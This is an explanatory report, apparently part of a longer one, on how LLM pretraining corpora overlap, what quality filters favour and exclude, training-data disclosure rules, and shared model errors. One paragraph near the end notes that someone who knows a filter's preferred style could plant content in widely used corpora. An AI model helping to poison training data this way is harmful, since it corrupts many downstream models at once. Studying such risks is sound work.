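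Some developers publish proportions, which are more informative. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages. Web text made up 85% of the first 8 trillion tokens, 75% of the next 2 trillion and 63% of the rest, or about 81% (9 trillion tokens) overall. The web corpora Hugging Face names are the four in the table, so the great majority of SmolLM3's training data came from DCLM and the FineWeb family.

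SmolLM3 and Apertus share more corpora than Ceron and colleagues report, because they omit FineWeb2 and FineWeb2-HQ from SmolLM3's training data, though Hugging Face lists both. With those added, SmolLM3 used every web corpus they list for Apertus except DCLM-Edu, which is a filtered version of a corpus SmolLM3 used. The two models were still trained on different amounts of each corpus, and Apertus covers far more languages. But although both are well-documented models from 2025, they are unsuitable for a comparison that requires models trained on independent web text.

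### Corpora made from other corpora

Two corpora with different names may contain much of the same text because one was made from the other. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. Hugging Face made the SmolLM-Corpus for an earlier model by removing duplicates from FineWeb-Edu and adding educational Python code and Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a language model. Its web pages came from Common Crawl through FineWeb and then FineWeb-Edu, and no step could restore a page that an earlier filter had dropped.

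Dolma 3 is a new corpus with its own list of pages, but it is closely related to DCLM-Baseline. The Allen Institute drew its web text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, but used DCLM's extracted text for the snapshots that DCLM had already processed. Its filters closely follow DCLM's, and its quality classifier was trained on the same two sets of good examples, plus two collections of conversations with AI assistants. The institute also used DCLM-Baseline to work out the first topic proportions for its web text, expecting them to carry over to Dolma 3.

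Smaller parts of a training corpus can be copied from older datasets. Olmo 3's arXiv papers, which stop at April 2023, come from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical corpus that took them from RedPajama. Its copy of Wikipedia comes from the original Dolma and dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model's release. Developers reuse such copies because someone has already cleaned them, but any mistakes in the cleaning, and any errors in the articles at the time, then pass to each later model.

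Shared descent also makes it hard to find models that have no data in common. To rule out shared datasets as an explanation for their results, Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which have no major web corpus in common. But the tabulation lists arXiv and books as sources for both OLMo 2 and Falcon 2, and RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 are both large selections from Common Crawl. These two corpora very probably contain many of the same pages, so "non-overlapping" describes the corpora's names more accurately than their text.

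### Models built for national independence

Several governments and publicly funded groups have trained models to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. If these models learned from separate corpora, training data would be less concentrated than the rest of the table suggests.

All the web corpora listed for Apertus, the Swiss model, belong to the FineWeb and DCLM families. EuroLLM, a model for the languages of the European Union, has the most varied list in the table, with six web corpora. But one of these is FineWeb-Edu, and the others also draw largely on Common Crawl, including mC4, the multilingual version of Google's C4. EuroLLM is therefore more independent than Apertus in its choice of filters, but its raw data comes from much the same source.

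Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on an improved version of its own FineWeb2 corpus, filtered by a machine-learning group at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Hugging Face's training-data summary for SmolLM3 lists "FineWeb2", but the link leads to the filtered version, FineWeb2-HQ. The Swiss model Apertus also learned from FineWeb2-HQ, and EPFL is one of the institutions behind it.

Falcon is the best example of a national project with its own corpus. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the Abu Dhabi government, made RefinedWeb from Common Crawl in 2023. The DCLM team later reproduced RefinedWeb's recipe as a starting point for DCLM-Baseline. The Emirati project thus influenced later American corpora rather than borrowing an American recipe.

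A national model trained on a shared corpus can still give a government control over the model's parameters, hosting, compliance with copyright law and quality in a local language. But a government that also expects the model to have learned from different texts than other models did mostly won't get that from Apertus or EuroLLM, at least for English. Poland's PLLuM and France's Luciole could also be checked, since summaries of their training data are public.

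### Two corpora from other sources

Common Pile and Common Corpus are the most serious attempts so far to train models on text from outside the usual web corpora. Their makers mainly wanted to avoid copyright problems. The original Pile had drawn takedown requests, and developers need to be able to share a corpus legally before others can check it.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanied EleutherAI's announcement, describes 8 terabytes of English text from 30 sources. The team accepted only text in the public domain or under a license that allows anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include research papers, US patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. The team excluded text written by language models because it is unclear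 whether anyone can license the output of a model that learned from copyrighted text.

Licenses are hard to verify. People often repost copyrighted works with open licenses they had no right to give, which the team calls "license laundering". The team rejected some large sources for this reason. It included some web pages from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl. A Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to a photograph, so after a manual check of the 1,000 largest domains, the team kept only those where everything had an open license.

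The corpus also shares some sources with the others. Its scientific papers are a filtered version of peS2o, and its code is the openly licensed part of the Stack v2, which is also the source of Stack-Edu.

To test Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's first and second Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation. EleutherAI also reports a comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a single corpus. The model trained on Common Pile did better than those trained on Common Corpus and two smaller open collections, about as well as those trained on The Pile and OSCAR, and worse than the one trained on FineWeb.

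EleutherAI attributes the gap to FineWeb's far larger starting pool, which lets its makers discard more data and still have enough. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. FineWeb's makers also chose their filters using similar tests, which may have given FineWeb an advantage in this comparison.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, in which at least nine languages have 10 billion tokens or more. Its six parts cover government documents, cultural heritage, science, code, the web and structured data. The government part has 407 billion tokens, and much of the heritage part dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

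Langlais and colleagues also measured how little Common Corpus resembles a normal web corpus. Among the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, the overlap with Common Corpus was less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names. One reason is that Common Corpus includes large sets of PDFs, while web crawlers mostly collect ordinary pages and so often get a paper's abstract without the paper. The team trained two small models that performed comparably to others of their size.

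The two teams disagree about what counts as open. Kandpal and colleagues object that Common Corpus doesn't keep full license information for every document and relies partly on OpenAlex, a research-paper catalog that lists some licenses incorrectly. They also note that Common Corpus has much less English text than Common Pile, although the two are almost the same size in terabytes. If the benchmarks in EleutherAI's comparison were mainly in English, having less English text could explain part of Common Corpus's lower score.

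Adoption of Common Corpus and Common Pile has been modest. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, has trained models on it, and Langlais and colleagues report that others have used it to make classifiers, synthetic datasets and benchmarks. Neither corpus appears in Ceron and colleagues' table of datasets, though most of the models they compared came out before Common Pile did.

Size is probably the main barrier to training only on openly licensed text. Recent models with published totals were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so a developer who used only this text would have to repeat it many times or accept a weaker model. Developers could more easily combine either corpus with others, but that would reduce the web corpora's share of the training data without replacing them.

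### What closed developers disclose

The most widely used assistants come from companies that don't release their training data. Their papers used to be fairly informative about it. OpenAI named the main sources of GPT-3's training data, and DeepMind published the filtering rules for Gopher's. EleutherAI says disclosure fell sharply after 2022 and blames lawsuits over training data. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that lawsuits kept them from publishing work on data. EleutherAI campaigns for open data, so it isn't neutral, but the drop in disclosure is easy to see in the companies' papers.

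The details that companies still publish are more about their methods than their sources. For instance, Meta and Microsoft both used filters to select educational content, which suggests that they prepared their data in somewhat similar ways but doesn't show which pages they kept.

Lawsuits can also reveal facts about training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had trained models on Times articles, and legal challenges led to the removal of Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used. Such cases concern particular publishers or authors. They can establish that a company used a text but rarely require it to describe the rest of its corpus.

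Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act creates a broader duty. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Regulators could enforce this only from August 2, 2026, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. After a long search, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major company.

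Publication has improved since then. By autumn 2026, the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab grades each summary on transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (how well people can find and act on it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
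| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models for which it could find no summary, though it believes they need one. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

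Even a perfect training-data summary under the EU AI Act would only partly show whether models share a common canon. The summaries give the size of the data in broad bands, the date when collection stopped, and yes-or-no answers about kinds of source, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that compares them field by field. The law firm Pinsent Masons says a developer that crawls the web must also list the websites that supplied the most data.

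The template has a field for large public datasets, where Hugging Face lists DCLM and FineWeb-Edu for SmolLM3. A company that had downloaded FineWeb should list it there too. But if the company ran FineWeb's filters over pages from its own crawler, it could truthfully report that it had crawled the web without mentioning the filters. The template asks how developers respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but not how they judged quality. Completed templates can therefore show that two models used the same dataset, but not that their developers applied the same quality filters.

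No public document gives the proportions of the leading closed models' pretraining corpora or the quality filters used to build them, so it is unknown whether these models learned from largely the same data as SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Some overlap is likely because the companies have access to the same archive and published research, but they also have the money to crawl, license and generate text that nobody else has.

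### The effective number of corpora

A single number can summarize how concentrated the inputs are. If corpus *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the total, the effective number of corpora is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ².

If four corpora have equal shares, N is 4. If one corpus has half and two others have a quarter each, N is 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7, so the mix is about as concentrated as one with 2.7 equal corpora. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

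The seven models that Ceron and colleagues tabulated allow a rough estimate of the effective number of corpora. Each model gets one vote, divided equally among its web corpora. DCLM and its offshoots count as one corpus, as do FineWeb and its offshoots. Dolma and Dolmino are left out because they contain parts of both. DCLM then gets 2 of the 7 votes, FineWeb about 1.7, The Pile and RefinedWeb 1 each, and Nemotron-CC a half. Five corpora that only EuroLLM used get a sixth each. The effective number is 5.3.

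The estimate of 5.3 depends heavily on what counts as one corpus. It rises to between 9 and 10 if every named dataset counts separately, and drops to barely above 1 if only the original source counts, because nearly all of these corpora come from Common Crawl. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Without Falcon 2 and Pythia, which rely on older corpora, it falls to 3.5.

Counting by models also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large training run. A count by tokens requires each model's total. For example, of the models in the first table, SmolLM3 learned from 11.2 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 from 5.9 trillion in pretraining, the larger Comma run from 2 trillion, and Pythia from about 0.3 trillion.

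| | SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 count as one corpus | They count as two |
|---|---|---|
| By models | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| By tokens | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In this example, counting by tokens roughly halves the answer, because the models with unusual corpora were also trained on the fewest tokens. This would probably hold for a larger sample, since openly licensed text is scarce and The Pile is small by current standards. The example simplifies by treating all of a model's training text, including code and mathematics, as part of its main corpus.

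For anyone worried about shared mistakes, users are the most relevant unit to count by, but also the hardest. Suppose that three closed assistants serve 50%, 25% and 20% of users, and that models trained on one family of open corpora serve the remaining 5%. The effective number of corpora is 2.8 if the three companies' corpora are separate, and 1.1 if they are similar enough to count as one. The public record is not enough to distinguish these cases. Even 2.8 is low, because a few companies serve most of the users in this example, and people who all use one assistant depend on one corpus, however unusual it is.

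## How the corpora differ, and what they all leave out

The number of independent corpora depends on whether different filtered versions of Common Crawl differ meaningfully from one another. Mansour and Heckel tested this by training a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. If similar filtering recipes produced interchangeable text, the model would have done no better than chance.

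### Telling the corpora apart

The researchers first trained the 160-million-parameter model to predict tokens. They then replaced its last layer with one that outputs the name of a corpus, trained it further on 160 million tokens from each corpus, and tested it on 8,192 new passages per corpus. It identified the source of 74.8% of passages from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These three should be hard to tell apart, since their makers all relied on hand-written rules and deduplication and used no quality classifier. With Dolma's web pages and RedPajama-V2 added, the model got 60.7% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

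People find this much harder. Two machine-learning researchers looked at samples of C4 and FineWeb and then sorted 100 new passages, which took them an hour and a half on average. They got 63% right, not far above chance, compared with 87% for the model. Two people are a very small sample, but the paper's examples suggest why they struggled. A C4 passage about Jamie Oliver's scrambled eggs and a FineWeb passage by a lover of potato chips could easily have come from the same blog.

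Layout provides some of the clues, as the rewriting test with GPT-4o mini suggested. When Mansour and Heckel deleted only line breaks, list markers and extra spaces, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. They also gave a simpler classifier only the count of each word in a passage, and it got 63%. So the corpora also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, though no single feature explains the result. Dates may be another clue, since all of C4 comes from April 2019 and FineWeb covers many years.

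These differences carry over into models. The researchers tested three base models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B (RefinedWeb), DCLM-7B (DCLM-Baseline) and a smaller Hugging Face model (FineWeb-Edu). They generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting from a single token, and ran the classifier on them. It identified the right corpus 89.15% of the time, almost as often as for passages from the corpora themselves (89.76%). They had trained the classifier only on the corpora, so it can't have learned quirks of the three models' designs.

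Post-training weakened these traces without removing them. In a two-way test between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, accuracy was 99.0% on the original text, 97.4% on text from the two base models, and 89.1% on text from versions trained to follow instructions. DCLM-Baseline's distinctive blank lines probably explain some of this accuracy, and the models were continuing from a single token rather than answering questions. The experiment is good evidence that a corpus affects how its models write and what they write about, but it doesn't test whether they make the same mistakes. The published version of the paper, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, adds that such traces can make models generalize less well from one corpus to another.

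### How much text the corpora share

The classifier's accuracy also puts a ceiling on how much text two corpora have in common. Write P(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities of drawing passage x from each corpus. The overlap is

V = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)),

which is 1 if the corpora are identical and 0 if they have no passage in common. When a passage is equally common in both, no classifier can do better than guess, so the best possible accuracy in a two-way test is 1 − V/2. If a classifier has accuracy *a*, V can therefore be at most 2(1 − *a*).

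| Corpora | Accuracy | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and Dolma's web pages | 69.4% | 61% |
| FineWeb and RefinedWeb | 75.5% | 49% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% | 44% |
| C4 and FineWeb | 87.4% | 25% |
| DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu | 98.5% | 3% |

These ceilings are loose. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, and their true overlap is roughly 9%. The calculation also treats a page as two different texts if two programs extracted it differently, which helps explain the tiny figure for DCLM-Baseline. Two models may have learned from many of the same pages even if their corpora have a low overlap. FineWeb is so much larger than C4 that their overlap would be tiny even if FineWeb contained every page of C4.

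Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured overlap directly in *Nemotron-CC*, but between two quality classifiers rather than two finished corpora. They ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated highly, only 10.1% got a high rating from both.

By these counts, DCLM's classifier also selected about 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected. DCLM's classifier selected 11% of all tokens across 13 snapshots, so if the two classifiers' criteria were unrelated, it would have selected roughly 11% of FineWeb-Edu's documents. The actual overlap is about twice that, which is still low for two filters that are both supposed to find good text.

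The classifiers also favor different websites. Only 368 sites appear in both top-1,000 lists. Britannica and The Free Dictionary are near the top of FineWeb-Edu's list, while DCLM's includes LiveJournal, Fandom and fanfiction.net. A developer who combines the two corpora, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, therefore gets a much wider range of pages than from either corpus alone.

NVIDIA used this disagreement to make Nemotron-CC larger. Its team scored each page with three classifiers and kept the highest score, so a page needed to score well on only one of them. This raised the share of tokens rated as high quality to 25%, compared with 9% to 14% for the three classifiers separately. Two of the three were NVIDIA's own versions of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained on the same 460,000 pages with ratings from different language models. The combination is therefore less varied than three independent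 classifiers would be, and pages that all three score low still end up in the lower tiers.

### What the quality classifiers favor

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of pages the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers keep. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. Both classifiers increased the share of text about politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also favored encyclopedic articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums.

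Although the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers have low agreement on individual pages, they shift the mix of web text in a broadly similar direction. FineWeb-Edu's changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM's raised the share of a larger number of formats. DCLM's also kept by far the most text about entertainment and games, and the most comment sections and creative writing.

Wettig and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each to find out how much of a classifier's benefit comes from this change of mix. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. They then copied only the classifier's proportions of topics and formats, and chose pages at random within each combination. This raised the average to 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. The same procedure recovered 35% of the gain from DCLM's classifier,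 so its benefit must depend more on differences between pages of the same kind.

FineWeb-Edu's quality scores therefore depend in large part on a page's subject and format. Selecting pages by these scores lowered performance even on a standard benchmark, HellaSwag, where the FineWeb-Edu model scored 1.5 points below the model trained on unselected text. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mix for HellaSwag has more pages on hobbies, home life, fashion and beauty, while the best mix for MMLU has far more science.

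Their perplexity figures give a rough idea of the wider loss. On held-out text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions, the model trained on unselected pages scored 12.1, the DCLM model 14.0 and the FineWeb-Edu model 14.7. The held-out text probably resembled the unselected corpus. If so, both filters made models better at exams but worse at predicting what people usually write on the web.

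A page's style affects its classifier score separately from its subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5. About 6% of pages moved from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, the usual threshold (the paper's abstract gives 7%). The rewriting affected two NVIDIA classifiers similarly, and FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

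A rewriting model can add or tidy up information despite its instructions, so some of this increase may not be due to style. But it is hard to see why a sound explanation of how to raise chicks should need an encyclopedic tone to count as educational. A blogger's writing is less likely to get into such a corpus than that of an encyclopedist with the same knowledge.

The bias comes partly from Llama 3.1, the language model that supplied the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below the model's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

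A high score does not guarantee good text either. *propella-1* (2026) audits 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers. Higher tiers had better content on average, but the top tier still included heavy marketing, incomplete pages and pages with little information. Strict filtering can exclude plain but useful writing and still let in well-written advertisements.

### Whose writing the filters remove

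The best-known audit of exclusion, by Dodge and colleagues, examined C4's blocklist. They estimated each page's dialect from its vocabulary and found that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Words for sexual orientations were among the identity terms most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual. The figure was 36% in a sample of 50 that mentioned "gay".

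The researchers also grouped 100,000 removed pages by content. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. A model trained on C4 therefore had less text to learn from about some ordinary subjects, such as sexual health.

The blocklist nevertheless explains little of the scarcity of minority dialects. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus. If the blocklist had removed them at the same rate as other pages, the figure would have been about 0.1%. Most of the shortage must arise earlier, either because people use the dialect more in speech and on social media than on the pages Common Crawl collects, or because an earlier filter dropped the pages. The method for detecting dialects is also error-prone with so few examples.

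FineWeb's makers did not adopt the blocklist, but a quality classifier can disadvantage groups without a list of banned words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The classifier was more likely to give high scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

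Some of these differences may reflect the topics students chose or how heavily their articles were edited. The result is still a problem, because the classifier was meant to find good text and apparently measured similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users liked. Newer classifiers use different standards for good writing, so they would not necessarily score the same schools highest. Audits of the old classifier show that the problem exists, but not how large it is in FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline.

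In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "About" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted the creators' interests, social roles and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters on the sites. Some of the quality filters acted much like topic filters, which fits the later results of Wettig and colleagues. Whether a site passed these filters therefore depended partly on its creator's occupation, since a photographer and a scientist write about different things.

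Self-descriptions are more direct evidence of who wrote a page than guesses from dialect. But many sites have no "About" page, and the people who write one are more likely to run a business or have a professional reputation to promote.

### Languages and regions

Where people live also affects whether their English reaches a corpus. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for a sample of C4's pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. An Indian company may well use an American server, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance, but probably not by enough to explain Nigeria's ratio of over three thousand to one.

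Language filters can add to the problem. Lucy and colleagues found that they sometimes fail to recognize English from particular regions. A page from Lagos could be removed before reaching a quality classifier because its English differs from the filter's training examples. Nearly every English corpus begins with a language filter, so writers from these regions risk being left out of each one.

Gaps between languages are larger still. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) covers 300 writing systems, past and present. CC-100, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, contains 82 gigabytes of English and nothing in most of these scripts. Fukui found no usable paragraph on Wikipedia for 12 of the 45 scripts studied more closely.

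When a script has little text, models also tend to need more tokens to represent it. Developers usually choose a model's tokens by finding common sequences of characters in a body of text. A common English word can be one token, while a single letter of a rare script may take several. Fukui compared the number of tokens per character in each of the 45 scripts with the number for English. The ratio was 31.7 for Limbu, a script from the eastern Himalayas, and 20.9 for Adlam, which two Guinean teenagers invented in the 1980s to write Fulani. The four tokenizers he tested ranked the scripts in broadly similar order, though two of the tokenizers had the same vocabulary.

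The number of speakers alone accounted for 43% of the variation in this cost, and adding the amount of text on the web raised the figure to 79%. The paper also traces the shortage of text to imperial conquest, but the more conservative confidence interval for this indirect effect includes zero.

Larger languages have their own corpora, but the makers sometimes use standards of quality developed for English. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM quality-filtering methods for a Chinese corpus. It adopted the FineWeb-Edu method, which gave better results on Chinese benchmarks (0.329 against 0.305), though the difference across all benchmarks was negligible. The Chinese corpus and FineWeb-Edu have almost no text in common, but both consist of pages that resemble what a language model considers good material for school lessons.

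### Sites that refuse crawlers

Different filters remove different pages, but a page that Common Crawl never collected is missing from every corpus made from its archive. More website owners are now asking crawlers not to collect their pages. They can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, and responsible crawler operators follow it. They may also restrict crawling in their terms of service, which software can't easily read.

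The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report a sharp rise in restrictions in the year to spring 2024. By then, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. When sites' terms of service are also counted, 45% of C4 was restricted in some way.

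The 5% and 28% figures describe different problems. Losing 5% of a corpus would barely change its size, but the lost text is likely to be better than average, because news organizations and other professional publishers have more to protect than hobbyists and marketing sites. Refusals could therefore make the open web less accurate as training data.

Blocking a crawler has a limited effect on existing corpora because it does not delete older snapshots. If a newspaper blocked Common Crawl in 2023, FineWeb can still contain its earlier articles, but not the corrections and reporting it published afterward. Models trained on new open corpora may therefore have reliable sources for older events and mostly weaker ones for recent events. Companies that can pay for licenses may train on the missing articles, which would make their models less like open ones.

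### Blind spots and shared errors

Most of the omissions above create blind spots, which are subjects that models handle badly because their corpora contain little about them. Shared errors occur when models repeat something false from a source in their corpora. Adding text is the natural remedy for a blind spot, but correcting a shared error may require finding and removing text. Stricter filtering can reduce errors and enlarge blind spots at the same time.

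The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a clear example of a shared error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the articles were digitized, software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" from one to "electron" from the other. Decades later the phrase appeared in several Iranian papers, possibly through mistranslation, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

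To see whether language models had picked up the nonsense phrase, the researchers gave them excerpts from the old articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced it. The researchers thought the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, but they could not inspect the companies' corpora to confirm this.

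The test is better at detecting whether a model has memorized the phrase than whether it treats the phrase as a real term. A model that completes a garbled excerpt with its errors intact might never use the phrase when asked about microscopes. Still, more than 20 published papers contain the phrase, and some of their authors may have got it from a language model. Those papers can then enter later corpora as apparently independent sources, which makes the error harder to trace and models more likely to repeat it.

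### Four models on the world's scripts

Fukui argues that a much larger set of errors comes from a shared corpus. In early 2026 he asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of his 300 scripts, such as whether it runs from right to left or is used for religion. He compared the 12,000 answers with a database he had built earlier. The models were right 74.5% to 81.5% of the time.

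All four models were wrong on 172 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on only about five questions at those error rates. In 137 of the 172, the models attributed to a script a feature that it lacks according to the database. Of these, 75 concerned religious use. For instance, the models classed the Thaana script of the Maldives and the Manchu script as used for religion, but the database codes both as "no".

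Fukui attributes this to a stereotype in the texts that all the models learned from. Web pages describe the sacred uses of Hebrew or Devanagari at length but contain little about everyday uses of lesser-known scripts, so the models treat an unfamiliar script as religious, ancient or pictorial. He thinks the agreement comes from the corpus because the companies' designs and training methods differ too much to explain it.

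This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The first problem is the answer key. Fukui built the database with help from a language model, and he acknowledges that the religion question is open to dispute. People copied Buddhist sutras in Manchu script, so "yes" is a reasonable answer to whether it is used for religion. Other entries look wrong. In the key, Arabic and hiragana do not use diacritics and Egyptian hieratic does not run from right to left, but the models' answers match standard descriptions of these scripts. When four models agree on a correct answer, their agreement doesn't need to be explained by a fault in their training data.

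A separate problem is that the paper's method may inflate its headline correlations. For each of the ten features, Fukui took a model's error rate, subtracted the rate expected from the database, and correlated the results between models, finding values from 0.85 to 0.98. But the expected rate is the same for every model, and subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated series makes them correlate. If the expected rates vary about as much across features as the models' own error rates, this alone would produce a correlation of around 0.5. The paper reports weaker agreement for raw error rates, as we would expect if the subtraction inflated the result.

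Leaving out the religion question does not fix this, since the other nine features have the same problem. It does help with the count of shared errors. Of the 97 that remain, 62 are false attributions and 35 are failures to recognize a feature. Models' accuracy on individual scripts, which involves no subtraction, correlates at 0.37 to 0.58. The models therefore seem to do poorly on the same scripts, though some scripts would be difficult for anyone.

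Even genuine shared errors could come from post-training rather than pretraining. Mansour and Heckel found that their small classifier could not tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one popular set of prompts, and a stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's post-training data included answers written by GPT-4o. The models were easier to tell apart on two other sets of prompts, and this explanation covers only one of the six pairs in Fukui's study. Still, it shows that the four models may not be independent after pretraining.

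Alternatively, the models might draw the same wrong conclusion because they lack the same information, even if no page in the corpora contains the error. A person who knew only a few famous scripts might also guess that an obscure one was religious.

Researchers could test these explanations with open corpora by checking whether the models' errors match the claims in passages about each script, or by training otherwise identical models with and without those passages. Fukui did neither, and the companies behind his four models do not publish their corpora. His study is some evidence that models have similar misconceptions about scripts, but very little evidence about where those misconceptions come from.

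### How one bad source spreads

Other false or corrupted pages can spread as in the microscopy case. Once a page enters a crawl and passes the filters, it reaches every model whose developer uses the resulting corpus. It may also reach models trained on other corpora, if similar filters accept it. This can happen without anyone targeting the models separately or any developer making a mistake of their own.

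A shared source makes errors coincide, though it does not necessarily make them more common. Suppose five models learn from independent corpora, each with a 2% chance of containing a given falsehood. The chance that all five corpora contain it is about three in a billion. If the models share one such corpus, the chance that all five are affected is 2%. The expected number of affected models is 0.1 in both cases, but with a shared corpus a user can't discover the falsehood by asking another of the models.

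Deliberate corruption spreads in the same way. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that pretraining corpora are too large for people to verify, and that someone who knows which style a filter prefers could try to exploit that preference. A widely used corpus is a more attractive target than an obscure one because a single success would affect more models. But outsiders can search a public corpus for suspicious passages, which they cannot do with a company's private data.

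Corrections spread less easily than errors. If a website's owner fixes a page, the old version remains in earlier snapshots, in corpora made from them, and in models already trained on those corpora. A corpus maker can publish a cleaned version, but developers who downloaded the previous one have to notice the update and replace their copy, and existing models would need further training.

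## Whether models make the same mistakes

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions, so researchers can look for shared mistakes without seeing the models' training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The researchers took their data from two leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models on MMLU, which has four options per question. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 open models on a harder version of the test, in which most questions had ten options.

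Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Expected agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
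| Share of pairs above the expected rate | 97.5% | 100% |

When two HELM models both answered a question wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time on average, compared with the 67% expected if wrong answers were random.

Some pairs of models agreed much more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. A match this close is hard to explain by similar training data alone, and it suggests that some models on leaderboards are related in ways nobody has disclosed.

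### Which models err alike

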